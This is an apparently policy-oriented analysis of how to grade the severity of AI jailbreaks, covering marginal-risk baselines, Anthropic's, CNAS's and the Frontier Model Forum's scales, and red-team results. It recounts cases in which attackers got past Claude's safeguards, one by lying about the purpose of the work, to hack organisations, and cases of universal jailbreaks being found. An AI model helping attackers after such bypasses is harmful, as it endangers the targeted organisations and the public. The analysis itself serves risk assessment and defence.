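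In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. It bypassed Claude's safeguards by lying about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

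Claude mainly added speed and labour. The group relied largely on existing hacking tools, which a state-backed group could presumably have used without Claude, though with more staff or fewer targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical evidence for others to check its account. The company had an interest in showing that it could catch such attackers, but also some reason to be embarrassed that they had used its product.

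In a later case, reported by Bloomberg in February 2026, the security company Gambit Security said that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from several Mexican government agencies. Claude objected at first, but the hacker got past its safeguards. Claude then helped find weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach. Since nobody has identified the hacker, it is impossible to tell whether Claude supplied skills the hacker lacked or just saved time.

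The clearest sign of uplift comes from a case with no reported jailbreak. Also in February 2026, Amazon's security team said a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attackers got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, not through new flaws. Amazon judged that they had limited technical skill and that an operation on this scale would previously have required a larger, more skilled team. When they met well-protected systems, they generally moved on to easier targets.

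Amazon did not say whether the attackers had bypassed any safeguards. They may not have needed to, because much of what they wanted, such as scripts and step-by-step plans, resembles what an ordinary network administrator asks for. If they got help through such ordinary-looking requests, even an unbreakable safeguard would have stopped them only if it also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

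## Compared with what: search engines, older models or open-weight models?

Every estimate of uplift compares a model's help with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can determine whether a jailbreak counts as dangerous. In the computer-based biology study, novices with language models were far more accurate than novices with only the internet. If the second group had used the previous year's models, the gap would probably have been much narrower. The choice of alternative also matters for Fable 5. Someone with only a search engine might gain a lot from a model that finds software flaws, but if Anthropic's tests of other models are right, someone who could already use those models gained nothing from what Amazon's technique produced.

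### How developers came to use marginal risk

Marginal-risk reasoning became prominent in a dispute over open-weight models. Critics feared that anyone who downloaded one could use it to make weapons or run scams, and that nobody could recall it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that what mattered was how much these models increased the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed this added risk.

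They proposed a way to do so, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the model adds.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

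Anthropic's tests of other models in June concerned what attackers already had. The two steps about defences are easy to neglect, but the damage an attacker can do with a flaw also depends on how quickly the system's owner repairs it.

Developers now apply the idea to closed models too. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when judging marginal risk. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, provided doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Companies have since revised some of these frameworks, but the reasoning remains common. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to stop it finding software flaws that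 other widely available models could not easily find. As rival models improve, fewer flaws fall into that category, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

### The Log4Shell illustration

Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks uses Log4Shell to show how much the baseline matters. Log4Shell is a flaw in widely used logging software, and it became public in December 2021.

Suppose a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could. The scheme would rate that jailbreak as severe, because it would have given the attacker a way into a vast number of systems whose owners did not know they were exposed. If a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, the attacker gains nothing, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The scheme gives a jailbreak with no capability gain its lowest rating, zero, however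 easy it is to use. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the ratings differ because the baseline has changed.

This is the right way to grade what the jailbreak produced, but the flaw can still be dangerous even if the output scores zero. Attackers can use it to break into systems whose owners never installed the patch, though they don't need a frontier model to learn that the flaw exists.

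A zero also does not mean that the model is harmless. A model that could have found Log4Shell without help in 2021 might be able to find an equally serious unknown flaw today. Testing a model on Log4Shell now would not show whether it has this ability, because its training data almost certainly includes descriptions of the flaw. The known flaws in Amazon's report are limited as evidence for the same reason.

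### What the Beam trial can support

Reflection used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, as its baseline when it assessed Beam, which is also open-weight. People could already download K3, so the company wanted to know whether Beam would help a novice more than K3 did.

Its planning trial had 20 participants, none of whom had a scientific background or more than an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used K3, not knowing which model they were using. The plans were for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. An expert scored each one against 14 indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the stages in the right order.

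Reflection reports an average score of 6.6 for the K3 group and 0.4 for the Beam group, but eight of the ten people with K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that user, the K3 average would have been about 1.1. This person may have been unusually capable, and might have done as well with Beam.

Reflection describes the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but chance could easily have produced the difference. Nor does the result show that the two models are equally safe. If one of ten Beam users scores above zero, the usual 95% interval for the true proportion of novices who would make progress with Beam runs from less than 1% to about 45%. The trial does provide some evidence against a very large effect, in which most novices would make progress within five hours.

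A larger trial would narrow that range, but the average may be the wrong thing to measure. If one capable person is enough to cause a catastrophe, the score of 56 may matter more than the 17 scores of zero.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is a more dependable baseline than a closed one, because its developer cannot withdraw it. The uplift from jailbreaking a closed model therefore depends heavily on how much more capable that model is than the best open-weight models.

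Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models were six months to a year behind closed ones. The estimate predates the latest models of both kinds, and the gap varies by task. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. On those questions, an attacker would have gained very little by jailbreaking the closed model instead.

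A lead of a few months can matter much more in hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The models below are all closed. The Mythos result comes from a later evaluation than the one AISI reported in April.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
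| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The best result rose from no completed attacks to six in ten attempts within five months. If an open-weight model in April had matched the closed models of the previous November, a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos would have given attackers an important new ability. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less clear because each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between two and six successes could be due to chance.

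A lead like this is useful if defenders use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an open-weight model that is equally good. Once the flaws are repaired, the later model's ability to find them is much less useful, as with Log4Shell. But this takes time, because software companies have to issue repairs and their customers have to install them. In biology, a few months would usually achieve less, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than updating a program. A restriction that also takes the model away from defenders, as the June order did, wastes some of the lead it is meant to protect.

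*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing precautions on this gap. An open-weight model more capable than the closed frontier would face the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below the frontier would face a simplified evaluation. This would concentrate effort on the releases most likely to add something new. However, a model that needed an audit one year could need only light checks the next because closed models had advanced, even though the model itself was no safer.

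### Can small steps add up to a large risk?

The main objection to comparing each model with its predecessors and rivals is that each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The total risk can therefore keep rising even though no single release adds much.

Suppose each release raises the number of successful attacks by 5% over the previous one, and developers accept any increase below 10%. Every release passes, yet after ten there are 63% more attacks than at the start, and after 20 there are more than two and a half times as many. These figures are invented, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It singles out open-weight developers who compare a new release with their own previous one, because they cannot reverse a mistake.

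*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can pass such a test by splitting a large release that would fail into, say, four small ones. The problem gets worse with more developers. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, although each can truthfully claim to have added very little.

Reflection's assessment of Beam illustrates how this could happen. The company tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, above Reflection's reference score of 31%, which is itself higher than the median expert's score. Beam scored highest, 0.3 percentage points ahead of the next model. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its policy means the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar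 open-weight models. Scores on written questions do not measure uplift, so this is not evidence that Beam is dangerous. But comparing Beam with 12 models that all score above the median expert cannot show that it is safe, and the next developer can include Beam in its own comparison.

The LessWrong post also objects on moral grounds that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic could not excuse itself by pointing to an equally careless laboratory nearby. The comparison works well for accidents, because a second careless laboratory adds its own chance of a leak. It is weaker for misuse, because if an attacker can get exactly the same help from two models, the second may add almost no risk.

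But models are rarely such perfect substitutes. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may overestimate a rival's capabilities or miss some of its safeguards, and so mistakenly relax their own safeguards. An attacker may also be able to combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people who use a model, even if a similar one is already available.

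The objection therefore shows that a low marginal risk does not prove a release is safe. But restricting the latest model would not necessarily reverse the increase. In the invented example, withdrawing the twentieth model would leave 19 others in use, and attacks would fall by less than 5%.

### Fixed baselines, ceilings and joint assessments

Developers can stop the baseline from drifting by fixing it at a particular date. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. With that baseline, a new release cannot make the next one look safer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and recommends that they do.

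A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, becomes less useful for judging a particular jailbreak as time passes. Eventually almost every capable model will give much more help than those tools did, including models that nobody proposes to restrict. The comparison can then show that AI has made an attack easier, but not whether the latest jailbreak has made it easier still. The comparison is also getting harder to test, because search engines now offer AI-written answers and most participants will have used a chatbot.

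Developers also differ in whether they name a baseline at all. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds at three companies. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and do not name a baseline. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026 and has no formal cyber threshold.

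These differences affected both companies' decisions in April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and therefore added safeguards and opened a trusted access programme. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack more often than GPT-5.5, but did not trigger any requirement under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic withheld it from the public anyway. Because the policy lacked a threshold, Anthropic based that decision on its judgement at the time rather than on a standard it had published in advance.

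Another approach, usual in older industries, is to set an absolute ceiling on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit applies to an airline even if its competitors' planes are more dangerous.

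Aviation has a long record of accidents and equipment failures, whereas the worst AI harms have not happened. Anterola and colleagues still try to estimate the harm from cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm each success causes, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Their central estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a figure they take from California law, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access allows.

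These figures are very uncertain. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, their starting estimate of global cybercrime damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they leave out the benefit to defenders. The California figure is for a single incident, not a full year. The researchers call the calculation illustrative, and a government could not reasonably shut down a model based on it.

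They also propose a simpler rule that does not depend on the estimate. Any model that can complete AISI's entire simulated attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards, regardless of what other models can do. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met this condition. The threshold would not change over time, but evaluators would still have to decide whether success in a simulation without active defenders indicates a serious danger.

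A public body could also assess all available models together. Suppose two closed models offer attackers the same dangerous help and no open-weight model does. Each developer can correctly claim that withdrawing its model alone would achieve little, yet restricting both could remove most of the added risk. A joint assessment would reveal this and could cover what attackers can do by combining models. No developer can do this alone, because it cannot test its rivals' models with the safeguards removed. Withdrawing closed models will not remove a danger that comes from open-weight models, though an assessment can still identify it.

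The right baseline therefore depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to restrict one jailbroken model should compare the help that model gives attackers with the help they could still get after the restriction. That includes help from every open-weight model already in circulation and any closed model the government does not restrict. A fixed baseline or a ceiling is better for judging whether AI as a whole has made attacks too easy. If it has, and the jailbroken model adds little to the help available from others, the government has a reason to strengthen defences or act on several models at once, but little reason to withdraw only that one.

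## How much does one jailbreak tell us?

When officials first hear of a jailbreak, they usually know only that somebody got past the safeguards, and nobody has yet compared the model's output with what other models can produce. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can help them decide how much more worried to be. It requires estimates of how often people would find such a jailbreak in a dangerous model and how often they would find one in an acceptable model.

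### A jailbreak as evidence

Call a release dangerous if the public version of the model gives attackers substantial help that they could not get elsewhere, and acceptable if it does not. The rule is:

P(dangerous, given the jailbreak) = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability, before the news arrives, that the release is dangerous, a is the share of dangerous releases in which people find that kind of jailbreak, and b is the share of acceptable releases in which they do.

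The figures in this example are invented. Suppose p is 10%, so 100 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous. People eventually jailbreak almost every model, so suppose they find some jailbreak in 99% of dangerous releases and 95% of acceptable ones. A universal jailbreak that gives expert-level help is much rarer, so suppose they find that kind in 50% of dangerous releases and 2% of acceptable ones.

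| What people find | Dangerous releases (of 100) | Acceptable releases (of 900) | Chance that the release is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some jailbreak | 99 | 855 | 10.4% |
| A universal jailbreak giving expert-level help | 50 | 18 | 74% |
| No universal jailbreak of that kind | 50 | 882 | 5.4% |

News of some jailbreak should hardly change anyone's mind, because people would have expected it either way. The likelihood ratio, a divided by b, is only 1.04 for that news, compared with 25 for the universal jailbreak. Ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as news of some jailbreak would raise the probability only to about 14%, and ten reports of the same weakness would raise it less because they are not independent.

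Officials also have to allow for mistaken reports. Suppose people wrongly report a universal, expert-level jailbreak in 10% of the releases that have none. Most of those false alarms would concern acceptable releases, because there are more of them, so a report would raise the probability that a release is unacceptable to about 34% instead of 74%. The unconfirmed claim that five companies had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos through Fable 5 should get less weight for this reason.

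Tests on real models confirm that universal jailbreaks are easier to find in some than in others. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security research non-profit FAR.AI describes 1,500 attacks on each of four frontier models, all built from publicly documented techniques. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking, which is a looser definition than one requiring success across several fields. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while more than $14,200 of searching produced none for the other two.

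These results are about safeguards and don't show that Grok 4.5 is more dangerous than Fable 5, because a weakly protected model may also be less able to help with anything dangerous. A universal jailbreak is strong evidence of danger only when someone has confirmed that the help it unlocks is expert-level and hard to get elsewhere. How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how thorough it was. FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, and Rich Barton-Cooper write that other researchers did find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

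### Anthropic's draft scale

Officials and developers therefore need a way to classify a jailbreak. Earlier scores were of little use for this. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores techniques from 0 to 10 by how many companies and models they affect, how many subjects they work on and how good the output is. In its worked example, a technique scores 6.95 if it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces output of 80% quality. The formula doesn't account for what attackers could already do, so a technique that got commonplace information out of every model could score 10.

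Anthropic published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5 returned in July 2026. Its graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
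- Breadth is how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps secret, scores 0.

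Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different kinds of expertise, the first in hacking and the second in using AI models. A jailbreak may greatly help anyone who can make it work, yet be so unreliable that hardly anyone can.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a critical jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a low one.

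If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, graders may raise the computed level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is alarming enough by itself, because the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

### The axes from CNAS

Ben Hayum, a researcher at CNAS, had proposed a different set of four axes a few days earlier, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is whether a technique works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields. Depth is whether it works for one question and answer, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the output is, from things people can already get to things that enable severe harms otherwise out of reach. Diffusion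 is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Unlocks largely coincides with capability gain, and diffusion with discoverability. But Anthropic's scale has no axis for depth, which matters a great deal in hacking because a model that keeps working for hours may carry out much of the attack, while one that answers a single forbidden question gives only a piece of advice. Ease of weaponisation would capture some of this, since an attacker has less to do when the model does more, but a grader who looked only at how readily a prompt worked could miss it. CNAS has no axis for the skill needed to use a technique once someone has it.

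Universality also covers more kinds of tasks than Anthropic's breadth, which counts only offensive cyber tasks. Working on both hacking and biology would put a technique in CNAS's highest category, but Anthropic's graders could not record the biology.

Hayum wants the government to assess the overall risk and choose a response to match, rather than add up the CNAS axes. This leaves room for judgement, but two officials with the same facts could reach different verdicts. Anthropic's total is easier to check, but adding the scores assumes that an extra point for discoverability matters as much as an extra point for capability gain.

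### Scoring the Amazon report

The published facts about Amazon's report are thin, but they are enough for a provisional score on both sets of axes.

| What the grader judges | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's axes | Why the judgement is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain: zero | Unlocks: low | Anthropic made the comparison with other models, and nobody has published an independent repeat |
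| Range of tasks | Breadth: low, probably above zero | Universality: several prompts in one field | The technique exposed a number of flaws but produced only one exploit, and the types of flaw are not public |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth: probably short | Public accounts do not describe a long attack, but they do not rule one out |
| Skill needed to use the technique | Ease of weaponisation: probably high for getting answers, lower for a working attack | No separate axis | Press accounts describe a simple technique, but Katie Moussouris saw several manual steps |
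| Access to the technique | Discoverability: anywhere from zero to full marks | Diffusion: low at first, higher after press coverage | Amazon reported it privately, but others might easily have found it |

The jailbreak scores CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale because its capability gain is zero, which makes the other three rows irrelevant. At the end of June, Anthropic similarly placed the jailbreaks reported by then in its minor category. CNAS's axes produce no total, but most of the entries are low, which would point to a patch. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but acknowledged knowing little about the details.

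The draft's discoverability row can give one technique two conflicting scores. Anthropic gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and a zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's technique seems to fit both descriptions. Techzine calls it trivial, and if it was, other people could probably have thought of it too. It makes more sense to score the technique on how easy it was to find, since Amazon's silence would not have stopped anyone else from trying it.

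The overall result depends almost entirely on capability gain. Officials believed the technique could give access to the capabilities that set Mythos apart. If they were right, the gain would be 4 or close to it, the breadth would also be much greater, and the jailbreak would rank near the top of the scale. Its ease of use, which has no effect in the first scoring, would then make it more serious.

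A small disagreement about capability gain can change a jailbreak's rating a lot. Suppose a jailbreak scores 2 on each of the other three axes. If graders score its capability gain at 0, it gets CJS-0. If they score the gain at 1, its total is 7. This jump makes sense if the gain really is zero, because a jailbreak that adds no capability is harmless, however easy it is to use. But graders can rarely be sure that the gain is exactly zero, especially when the other models have been tested on only a handful of known flaws. They would do better to report a range, so that officials could see how much the rating depends on one uncertain score.

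A jailbreak that gives users no new capability can still be evidence that a release is dangerous. Officials might have reasoned in June that if something so simple got past Fable 5's safeguards, a determined attacker would soon find a worse bypass. Suppose people find a bypass this simple in 60% of dangerous releases and 30% of acceptable ones. Finding one would then raise the probability that a release is dangerous from 10% to about 18%. That increase would have been a good reason to test the model urgently on harder tasks, but a weak reason to withdraw it.

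Anthropic argues that the technique reached only the safety margin, and that a breach there reveals less about the protection around dangerous requests. This is plausible for finding known flaws, but less so for the exploit demonstration. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and found none, which is mildly reassuring about the protection overall, though it published its results four weeks after Anthropic added a new classifier.

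### Developers as their own graders

Anthropic's scale would have given Anthropic's own product the best possible rating in the incident that led the company to write the scale. That is a good reason to have someone else check the rating, though it doesn't make the rating wrong. Graders can only raise the computed level, but this rule doesn't help much here because a developer that wants a low rating can give low scores on the axes. A zero for capability gain alone ends the scoring at CJS-0.

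Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. They report that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixes. Both work for organisations whose researchers look for jailbreaks, so they may be inclined to rate such findings highly. They nonetheless support Anthropic's draft and want other developers to join in.

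They propose that developers publish their grading rules in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. In the long run, they want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected developer. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

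CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models. This would address the main weakness in the evidence about Amazon's report. Government graders also have biases, particularly if their superiors have already ordered a model offline, so they too would need to publish their reasons where they safely could.

Experience in computer security shows that people can rely too heavily on a severity score. For almost two decades, the industry has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic took as a model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts how organisations came to set repair deadlines by the score, although it does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how much damage an attack would do to a particular company. The US cybersecurity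 agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure that takes such facts into account.

Anthropic's draft has the same gap. None of its axes measures whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, although the company's first outline mentioned active attacks on power grids or banks as a mark of the most severe class. The axes also don't measure what the jailbroken model can access. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more serious against a model that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. That difference matters less for a decision about general access to Fable 5, where the main concern is attackers who use the model on their own computers.

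Resilient Cyber suggests that an independent standards body should own any jailbreak scale. It favours OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that project, but the concern about companies writing the rules for rating their own products is valid regardless of that connection.

### Careless competitors and combined jailbreaks

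Because Anthropic measures capability gain against what attackers can already get, a jailbreak's rating depends partly on how well other developers protect their models. If anyone can find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, attackers can already get whatever help a jailbroken Grok can give. A jailbreak that got the same help from Fable 5 would have little or no capability gain. If Grok's developer then fixed its safeguards, the rating of the Fable 5 jailbreak would have to rise, even though Fable 5 hadn't changed.

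The low rating would be accurate, since restricting Fable 5 alone would not deprive attackers of that help. But every developer could use such a rating as an excuse not to fix the weakness, and then none of them would. Graders could avoid this by recording both the gain over everything now available and the gain over the tools that would remain if other developers fixed their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that common practices might help to resolve.

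Grading jailbreaks one at a time can also understate their combined effect. Suppose a model's safeguards block five steps of an attack, and five researchers each find a narrow jailbreak for a different step. Each jailbreak scores low on breadth, and may add little by itself because the other four steps are still blocked, but an attacker who has all five can complete the attack.

Anthropic's draft lets graders raise a jailbreak's level if it is more dangerous in combination with others, but they first have to know about the others. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological and other weapons leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell another developer about a technique that works on that developer's model. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this. It is also unclear whether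 graders would consider combinations for a jailbreak with no capability gain, since scoring stops at that point. They should, because a jailbreak that is harmless alone can complete a dangerous combination.

### Using a cyber scale for biology

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work to biology and other fields where misuse could be catastrophic. The general idea applies to those fields, but several of Anthropic's scoring rules would give poor results there.

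Capability gain is the clearest example. Jailbreaks that help experts get the top score, and those that help only novices score lower. This is reasonable in hacking, where novices can already buy or download many tools. In biology, one of the main fears is that a model will let novices do what only trained people can do now, so a scale for biology would have to give such help a high score.

A jailbreak's breadth can also be a poor guide to its danger. A technique that works on only one software flaw is usually a minor problem, because the software's owner can fix the flaw. But a technique that gave effective help with only one pandemic pathogen could be disastrous, because nobody can immunize the population quickly. Anthropic's graders could raise the level if they judged the output severe enough by itself, but a scale that needs an exception for the worst case in a field is badly suited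 to that field.

Ease of weaponisation would have to be defined differently for biology. In hacking, a model may be able to turn its own answer into an attack, so the skill needed to prompt it is a fair guide to how much work remains. In biology, most of the remaining work is done in a laboratory and takes practical skill that even a perfect prompt can't replace. Laboratory trials are also slow, so a biology grade would at first have to rely on specialists' opinions of the output.

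CNAS's axes need fewer changes, because they refer to severe harms and fields in general. They are also vaguer, so officials would still have to decide what counts as a severe biological harm that someone could not otherwise cause.

### What became of the draft

The government took part in the early work on a common scale. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report from June, describes talks between the White House and Anthropic on shared criteria for jailbreaks. The two sides agreed that the government had no clear tools for assessing jailbreaks. They planned to classify each one by how deeply it broke the safeguards, what it exposed and what its practical consequences were. Anthropic then drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

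In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the second. The similarity suggests that the draft's main ideas have spread to an industry body, but it doesn't show that other companies have adopted the draft itself.

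The Forum also uses four axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each is scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again limits the final rating, and the baseline again rises as other tools improve. The Forum counts models with weaker safeguards among the alternatives available to an attacker, so here too one developer's weak safeguards can lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other developers' models.

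Under the Forum's framework, a jailbreak now gets the top score for capability gain, a 3, if it lets the model carry out cyberattacks about as well as a version without safeguards. The change is useful because officials should have asked nearly the same question about Fable 5 in June, namely whether Amazon's technique could unlock the abilities of Mythos.

The Forum also explains that a zero means developers should handle a jailbreak through their ordinary procedures, not that it is harmless or that they may ignore it. This makes it harder to use a low rating as an excuse for doing nothing. But the framework comes from an association of the companies whose models it would rate, so the objection to developers grading themselves remains. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a method for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, so there is still no equivalent for biology.

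The Forum is inviting comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework before then. CAISI does not appear to have adopted either scale.

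## If every safeguard can be broken, what can justify a release?

Grading a jailbreak's severity helps officials choose a response, but it assumes that developers should be allowed to release models that people can jailbreak, which currently means any model. It is less clear what a developer should have to show before a release, and which jailbreaks should make a government reconsider it.

### How long safeguards have held

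Developers expect attackers to get past their safeguards. In its statement on the June directive, which IT-Online reprinted, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that people will probably find universal ones eventually. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave noted that others did find a universal jailbreak of the model.

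A reassuring test result can also go out of date within months. CNAS recounts that in tests reported in January 2026, Anthropic's defences withstood over 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. AISI developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder, and on multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

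The table's results for Claude models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the document of test results it published with the model, and from the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

| What the testers attacked | Testers | Effort | Most they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Six hours | A universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several steps of a malicious task |
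| Fable 5 | Participants in a private bounty programme | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Participants in a public bounty programme | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | An exploit for one flaw in the Firefox browser |
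| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | Four exploits, each with a weaker model supplying the critical steps |

CNAS's and Anthropic's accounts of Fable 5 can both be right, though they seem to conflict. CNAS mentions AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 straight after the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, as further evidence that attacks had become easier. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The system card explains the difference. AISI's technique could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal only if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks. At launch, Anthropic said only that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks. AISI may have found one for single questions within hours, but its summary does not give the share of requests that succeeded.

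The table also doesn't prove that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.5. AISI warned against comparing the times, because it had little time to test Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The bounty programmes were also limited, because participants could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them.

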